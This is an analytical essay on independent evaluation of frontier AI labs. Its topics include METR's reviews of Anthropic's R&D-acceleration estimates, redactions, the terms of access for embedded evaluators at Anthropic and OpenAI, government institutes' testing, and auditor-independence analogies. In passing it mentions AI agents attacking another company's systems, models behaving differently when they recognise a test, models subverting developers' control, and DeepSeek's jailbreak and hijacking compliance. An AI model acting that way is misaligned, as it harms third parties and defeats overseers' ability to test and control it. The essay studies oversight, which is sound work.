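METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do research on its own in the key fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. So an invited reviewer can publicly reject a sponsor's argument, but this case doesn't show what would happen if the reviewer also rejected the conclusion.

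METR wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

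Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. The report covered the period to 15 July and disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production software.

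Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this rating as unchanged but held with noticeably less conviction, because models were scoring so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the tests could no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. The February report that METR reviewed had called the risk "very low", so Anthropic may have raised the rating between the two reports.

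METR also read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

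In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

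The two organisations had much the same numbers. They disagreed partly about how to describe an estimate just below the threshold, and partly about how sure a company must be before it treats a threshold as crossed. If there is a 45% chance that the true figure is above two, a company that acts only when crossing is more likely than not would wait, while one that acts on any serious possibility would respond. The second rule makes more sense for an early warning, because waiting for near-certainty defeats the purpose of the warning. But it also produces more false alarms, which can be expensive if the response involves delaying a model.

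### What METR measured in the autumn

METR's other November document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns a later period. METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their combined effort equaled that of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

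Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. METR's list of what it had access to, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcount, staff surveys and Anthropic's analyses of its own progress. METR also interviewed about fifteen key staff on a range of topics, excluding the most sensitive. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information.

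The main public estimate comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses the pattern of results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

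| Calculation | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The confidence interval in the first row allows for noise in the scores but assumes that METR's method is right. The range in the second row comes from changing the method, so it better shows how much the result depends on an analyst's decisions. Its lower end would mean almost no acceleration.

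Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would directly affect the main estimate. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13 points, the ratio falls to about 1.5 with no change in the recent scores.

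According to thezvi, adding the latest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. An outsider who applied the same index only to models on sale could therefore have found less acceleration.

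Anthropic had reasons to want either a high or a low figure. A high one would put the company over its own threshold, but it would also support chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that the industry should slow down, and it might impress investors before the company's planned flotation. The company's interests could explain any of these estimates equally well, which was Woolgar's complaint about explanations based on interests.

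### Disputes about data and disputes about definitions

Retesting old models, if Anthropic has kept them, could resolve some of the uncertainty by showing whether its early scores were too low. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it holds that conclusion loosely because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

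The choice of what to count as progress is harder to settle. The AECI measures well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, also gives a reason the index could err in the other direction: real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than the AECI suggested. Better data on messy tasks would help, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give those tasks.

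Staff estimates, by contrast, measure perceived productivity. The Indian Express reports that people using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure came partly from informal polls on the company's messaging system, and METR found such reports difficult to interpret. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company's models would not necessarily improve 12 times as fast. If a 12-day project consists of six days of work and six days of waiting for a training run, making the work 12 times faster shortens the project to six and a half days, which is less than twice as fast.

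The 2024 policy left open whether to count all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and stressed how uncertain this was. On the simplest calculation, an acceleration of 1.9 times adds 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. A company that counted only acceleration caused by AI would be further from the threshold than one that counted all of it, even if both accepted METR's figures.

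The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's 2024 definition compared progress with the average for 2018–2024, while METR used March 2024 to October 2025. If progress had already been 20% faster in METR's period than in Anthropic's, an acceleration factor of 1.9 against METR's baseline would be about 2.3 against Anthropic's, or about 1.5 if progress had been 20% slower. The 2024 test also concerned the world's most capable model, so someone applying it literally could argue for using the figure that includes other developers, or for tracking only whichever model is in the lead.

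METR's assessment gives the view of most of the staff who worked on it and mentions disagreement within the team. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom thezvi quotes, compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her claim is stronger than the one in METR's review, which called a crossing plausible and concerned the models of 15 July.

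On 5 November Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress and where the company stands in relation to its policy. To resolve the disagreement, the report would need to give the baseline, the metric and the level of certainty that the company requires, as well as a new estimate.

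### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both November documents before publication. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, METR could state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

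The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. Unlike the redactions, which affected what METR could tell others, dropping the check affected what it could find out.

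According to METR, Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that exactly what drives the speedup was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it would show competitors how to achieve the same speedup, worsening the risks that worried METR.

The safety argument is reasonable for a training method that others could copy. It is less clearly a reason to withhold a summary figure, although competitors might learn from a precise enough figure which kind of research is producing results. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing what Anthropic removed. Commercial and safety concerns would also lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions alone which mattered more.

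METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Because the evidence is redacted, the public cannot weigh it or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, and has to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR considers ideal. thezvi inferred that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but another reader could find that such ambiguous evidence weakens the case.

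An auditor would need the underlying scores to recalculate the 1.9 estimate with different definitions, just as Yule needed Pearson's eight shades of eye colour. METR did some of the recalculation itself and published the resulting range, so readers at least know the estimate varies with the method.

### Governments change the labels

Governments also pay for tests of dangerous capabilities, and they have changed what they ask their institutes to look for. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, such as committing fraud and creating images of child sexual abuse.

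The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Its published work largely supports him. Before the change, it tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, whether they could act autonomously, and how easily users could get round their safeguards. It kept testing all of these afterwards and continued to study how AI persuades people. The work on crime was new. Any loss is harder to see, because it would consist of bias studies the institute might otherwise have done.

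In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre kept its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but the department also told it to compare American AI with foreign systems, look for hidden flaws and malign influence in the foreign ones, and resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. In a plan published the following month, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

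About ten weeks later, CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Measure | What CAISI reported | Had the institute tested this before? |
|---|---|---|
| Software and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks | Yes |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get round safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models | Yes |
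| Resistance to hijacking | Agents using that model were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions | Yes, in early 2025 |
| Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones | No |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less for similar performance | No |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January | No |

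The test of party narratives is the clearest case here of a sponsor choosing a category, because the White House asked for it in a public document before CAISI ran it. The question is legitimate, since chatbot users have reason to care whether a model repeats a government's propaganda. But CAISI did not test whether any of the models repeated misleading claims by the American government. A fairer test would ask every model about disputed claims from several governments.

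The new instructions had less influence on the security results, because the institute had already worked on safeguards and hijacking under its old name. The choice of models for comparison still affects those results. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without the company's filters, so the closest American comparison is a model that is also downloadable. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was.

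### Who wrote Europe's list of risks

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

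The code was written by independent experts whom the European Commission's AI Office appointed to chair the working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, could comment, and developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that these workshops gave developers privileged access to the drafting.

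The list shrank from six risks in the first draft, in November 2024, to four in the final version. Two of the original six, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination, are no longer separate categories. Automated research can still come up under loss of control, so its removal may be mainly a change of label. Discrimination does not fall under any of the final four, although the AI Act's explanatory passages mention it as a possible systemic risk.

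The order of events is consistent with successful lobbying, since the final list is close to what the large developers already tested for. But the experts also had a legal reason to leave out discrimination. The act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate against job or loan applicants. Comments on the drafts, and the chairs' reasons for each change, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

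This change affects the tests as well as the label. A developer that signs the safety chapter must also judge for itself whether its model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. If it decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, the code does not require it to measure discrimination.

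## Who chooses outside AI evaluators and controls what they publish

An outside evaluator can turn down a developer's money and still depend on the developer in other ways. METR took no fee for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, but it relied on the company for data and free use of its models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier forum post, quotes a statement on METR's website that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it non-public access and compute credits, which pay for computing up to a set value.

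The number of credits an evaluator receives can affect a result even if nobody discusses the result. Suppose an evaluator gives a model long tasks that cost $500 per attempt, and the model succeeds 30% of the time. With credits for 100 attempts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. With credits for 25, it is about 18. If the developer's threshold is a 40% success rate, the larger test indicates that the model is below it, but the smaller test is inconclusive.

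A foundation could pay for the other 75 attempts, but it couldn't supply the model. An evaluator who hopes to get access to the developer's next model therefore has a reason to be tactful about this one. This incentive doesn't show that anyone has softened a finding. In May 2026, METR publicly rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research, and Anthropic later gave METR more access.

### Who pays the evaluators

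| Support | Example | Possible influence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' fees | OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Free computing and model access | METR | The developer affects how much testing is possible, and on which models |
| Philanthropy | METR's donors | Donors favour the risks that worry them |
| Investors and customers | Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | The evaluator needs commercial relationships with developers |
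| Governments | The British and American AI institutes | Ministers set priorities, and developers still control early access |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that assessors may be paid in cash or credits, that some decline payment, and that payment never depends on the result. This last condition removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a paid assessor may still want to be hired again.

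Philanthropy gives METR more freedom. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, for work that includes studying autonomous capabilities, AI that improves itself, and incidents. With that much money, METR can withstand losing a developer's goodwill, at least financially. But its donors also influence which questions it has the money to study, and people who worry about loss of control over AI may not want to pay for a study of hiring discrimination.

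AI companies may also want to buy commercial evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might one day be for sale has reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

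Government institutes don't need developers' money, but they have no general right to test unreleased models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

### Who designs a test and who can run it

The distinction between design authority and infrastructure authority comes from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which also divides design authority into framework authority and content authority. Framework authority is the power to set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. Content authority is the power to contribute tasks, data or languages under somebody else's rules.

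They searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for AI evaluation projects concerning Africa between November 2022 and December 2025. They examined 47 of more than 200 candidates closely and kept 12. Three researchers independently coded each project from public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They rated a team's independence as "high" if it controlled design, execution and publication, and "partial" if it controlled design and publication but relied on resources that someone else could withdraw.

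| Who held design authority | Who held infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, or shared with Kenya | Outsiders | Two joint exercises by AI safety institutes; a medical chatbot study; a fetal ultrasound study | None or minimal in the joint exercises; not assessed in the others |
| African teams | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which test models in African languages | Partial |
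| African teams | Nobody, since they ran no models | A critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in universities | Covers their own analysis only |
| African teams | Partly African | Lelapa AI's language model | Partial |
| African teams | African teams | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti, a study of sentiment in tweets | High |

Masakhane, a community of African researchers, designed the Uhura benchmark and translated its questions into six languages. It then tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI. Masakhane could publish its findings, but it saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and either company could have ended its access.

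The ultrasound study ran on a single ordinary graphics card in Spain, so expensive hardware was not always the obstacle. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and the paper credits ten people from African institutions as co-authors for collecting images, but it documents no African role in the design or analysis.

None of the teams that had design authority without infrastructure authority achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly guarantee this result, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The cases still show that a team can have design authority without infrastructure authority, and that designing a good test did not give these teams a secure way to keep running it.

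### Three joint tests by governments

To find out whether the pattern was due to scarce resources in Africa, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They recorded what each of the ten members did in each exercise. This gave them 29 records, because the United States missed the third exercise.

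The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In February 2025, Singapore tested two models in ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for human reviewers, while Kenya reviewed and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. By July, Kenya was writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring framework. Kenya had gained control over the content of its tasks, but the records contain no evidence that it had gained the means to run them.

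Three other institutes, those of France, South Korea and Australia, did not lead the July exercise but contributed substantially to its design and ran models. Canada is a rich country but has no recorded model runs in any of the exercises, so national income cannot fully explain who ran the tests. Canada and Kenya may also have chosen their roles.

The division mattered for scoring because Kenyan staff were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the automated scorer. In July the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The records can't show whether giving Kenyan staff control of the scorer would have reduced the errors.

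The study's sample of twelve projects with public records is small and probably unrepresentative, and two of the three joint exercises appear in both parts of the study because Kenya took part in them. Some roles may have existed without being mentioned in the reports, and most contracts with technology companies are confidential. The study also covers no outside team working inside a leading AI developer, so applying its findings to METR or Apollo Research means extending them beyond the cases it examined.

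### Does a grant belong to the evaluator?

Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count a technology company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

The choice matters most for Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of computing on specialised chips. If the grant counted as partial control of infrastructure and Sunbird's independence were still rated high, a team could be highly independent without fully controlling its infrastructure. If its independence were also lowered to partial, SAfriSenti would be the only project still rated highly independent. SAfriSenti had no specific funding, used university computers and paid for cloud services itself.

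The rule is reasonable for a single study. Hewlett had no say in Sunbird's design, and the team was free to publish. The rule is less convincing over several years, because the foundation can decide whether to fund another study and on what subject. A grant can also include a developer's money. IrokoBench received support from the Lacuna Fund, whose backers include Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. IrokoBench counts as externally controlled anyway, but under the rule a project funded entirely by such a grant could count as controlling its own infrastructure.

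The treatment of credits is also uneven. Lelapa's free computing from Microsoft counts as partial control, but Uhura and AfroBench, which also ran on credits, count as externally controlled. The difference may be justified because Lelapa was testing a model it had built, which no company could take away. For an evaluator of commercial models, access to the model may matter more than who pays for the computing. METR, for example, controls the money it receives from donations but not its access to unreleased models.

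### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic described three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the first level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, the evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly. The third level adds access similar to an employee's.

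SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the first level. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

METR is the only evaluator at the third level. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can remove information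 in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November report on acceleration. That is a broader right than the October announcement describes, so the announcement doesn't seem to cover all of METR's work at the company.

Anthropic also published four conditions for evaluating the most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's arrangement does not meet the fourth condition, because it requires approval to publish. On independence, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess, or who depend on it financially or operationally. Donor funding helps METR meet the financial requirement.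 The operational requirement is hard to meet for any team that works on a developer's computers, in its offices and with its data.

Anthropic compares its approach with that of bank regulators, who place resident examiners inside large banks. The access is similar, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its regulator.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it much more control. Excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show that assessors had to submit research for written approval before publishing it. Findings about unreleased models and the terms of the agreement were both confidential, so an assessor could not freely explain what it had agreed to. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Reviewing for accuracy can catch mistakes, but it also lets a company dispute an interpretation before readers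 see it.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's publications, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not remove material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may describe the limits on its work and explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

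Developers chose the evaluator in every arrangement below.

| Developer and evaluator | Who sets the questions | Access | Redactions and consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Anthropic's report sets the subject: chemical and biological weapons | More limited than METR's | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic and METR | METR assesses risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions | No veto; redactions in predefined categories |
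| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert their developers' control | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Redactions of confidential information; special rule for staff conversations |
| OpenAI and METR | METR sets priorities within one large training run | Intermediate versions of the model, its outputs and monitoring records | Publication after OpenAI's redactions |
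| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after initial training | Material relevant to those tests | Publication after OpenAI's redactions |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal workings of models | Publication after OpenAI's redactions, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks of the four assessors, which differ enough that calling them all "embedded" can mislead. METR can decide what to look for inside a training run, which gives it real but narrow authority over design. Goodfire will publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, since helping a company debug its training differs from telling the public whether the training was safe.

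Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could check the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also means that a true account from a well-informed employee may never reach readers.

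### Why developers keep control, and why evaluators agree

Developers have good reasons to withhold some material, besides the worry about competitors that Anthropic raised over METR's report. Some safety information could help people misuse a model, and customers expect their conversations to stay private. Evaluators can usually measure a model's capabilities without seeing those conversations, but they might need some of them to check how well a company detects misuse.

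Model architecture is a harder case because it is a valuable trade secret but can also affect whether people can follow a model's reasoning or notice that it is misbehaving. CNA cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that disputes arise because the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. A developer who sincerely wants to protect a secret can therefore still remove the evidence that readers most need.

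Reuters earlier reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Another person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic became more open during them. At the time, METR was pressing for private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about limits. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR promises to describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations in its report.

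Evaluators justify accepting restrictions by arguing that testing a finished model from outside misses too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm while a company is still using it internally, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo wanted the same access as an employee but agreed to less.

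Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project for six people. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's announcement restates these questions as claims, such as "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use."

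A claim of that kind is difficult to confirm from a small sample. If Apollo checked 1,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and found no subversion, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 sessions in a million. If OpenAI chose the model and the period, the result would be even weaker evidence about other models and periods. Apollo can report this uncertainty but would need more access to remove it.

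UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo may suggest names. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

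By December Apollo was more critical in public. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce also said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. If Apollo's description is right, the narrower scope could leave it unable to answer the agreed questions, even if OpenAI removed nothing from the final report. Because Apollo had the right to describe such limits, it could at least complain while the pilot was still under way.

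### The promise of employee-like access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues that the November agreements fall well short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, she says that only two of the four assessors appear to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

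She objects that evaluators may not know what to ask for. A list of relevant documents helps only if the person who wrote it knew where the problems were, and people working on a system often know about problems that nobody has documented. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, so an employee with a complaint about the company might well decide not to talk to Apollo.

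OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because no one forced OpenAI to make them, but agrees that they do not fulfil Altman's promise. The White House Accord, which OpenAI cites, is voluntary but created political pressure for independent assessments.

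OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors got employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

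Korbak's former role gave him direct knowledge of how OpenAI worked with evaluators, but he also has a grievance because the company fired him. His role alone doesn't show that contact with evaluators led to his dismissal, and Boise State Public Radio does not report that the other two had the same role. Dated internal messages about the dismissals would be better evidence, as would a comparison with how OpenAI treated other staff who dealt with evaluators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who believe they could lose their jobs for speaking to an evaluator will be less willing to do it. An approved list may reassure the people on it, because OpenAI has explicitly allowed them to talk, but it does little to reassure anyone else.

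## Arrangements that separate payment from the choice of criteria

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work inside them, much as companies in other industries choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on what happens when companies lose that choice comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

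### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat requires many industrial plants to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. The plant normally hires and pays the auditor. The state already required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, could revoke the certificates for false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were probably reporting readings they had not taken.

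The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four changes.

| Change | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Each plant had to use the auditor it was given |
| Central payment | A common pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Re-checks | Staff of engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings |
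| Accuracy pay, in the second year | The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest 40,000 or 35,000 |

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, the plants' auditors had reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

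About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system had average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than plants in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of that gap. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some changes would probably not work alone. For example, if a central pool pays but the plant still picks the auditor, a lenient auditor will still get more work. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. But something else that affected only these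 plants at the start of the second year could also explain the jump.

The four changes addressed only whether auditors reported readings honestly. The state had already fixed the pollution limits and the format of the report, and none of the changes let an auditor add a pollutant or question a limit. If industry had persuaded the state to set the limits just above what plants already emitted, true readings would have clustered just below them. Only the auditors' reported readings did, so the limits probably were not set that way. The readings provide no evidence about pollutants missing from the list.

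### Fixing the questions in advance

Clinical researchers enter a trial's main outcome in a public registry before the trial begins, with the scale they will use and the date of measurement, as a remedy for choosing the outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a useless drug is tested on five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. A company that can pick its main outcome afterwards has a 23% chance of at least one success to advertise, compared with 5% if it has to name the outcome first.

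Registration works only if somebody compares the published article with the registry. A vague entry, such as "improvement in symptoms", also leaves the company free to choose a scale later. The greater weakness is that a sponsor can register whichever outcome suits it, as long as it does so before seeing the results. Merck could have registered stomach problems as the main outcome of its Vioxx trial without changing anything else about the design.

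*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. Independent verification organisations would be licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Before testing, the evaluator would record the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects and the methods. The evaluator would have to justify later changes, and the report would separate planned tests from exploratory ones.

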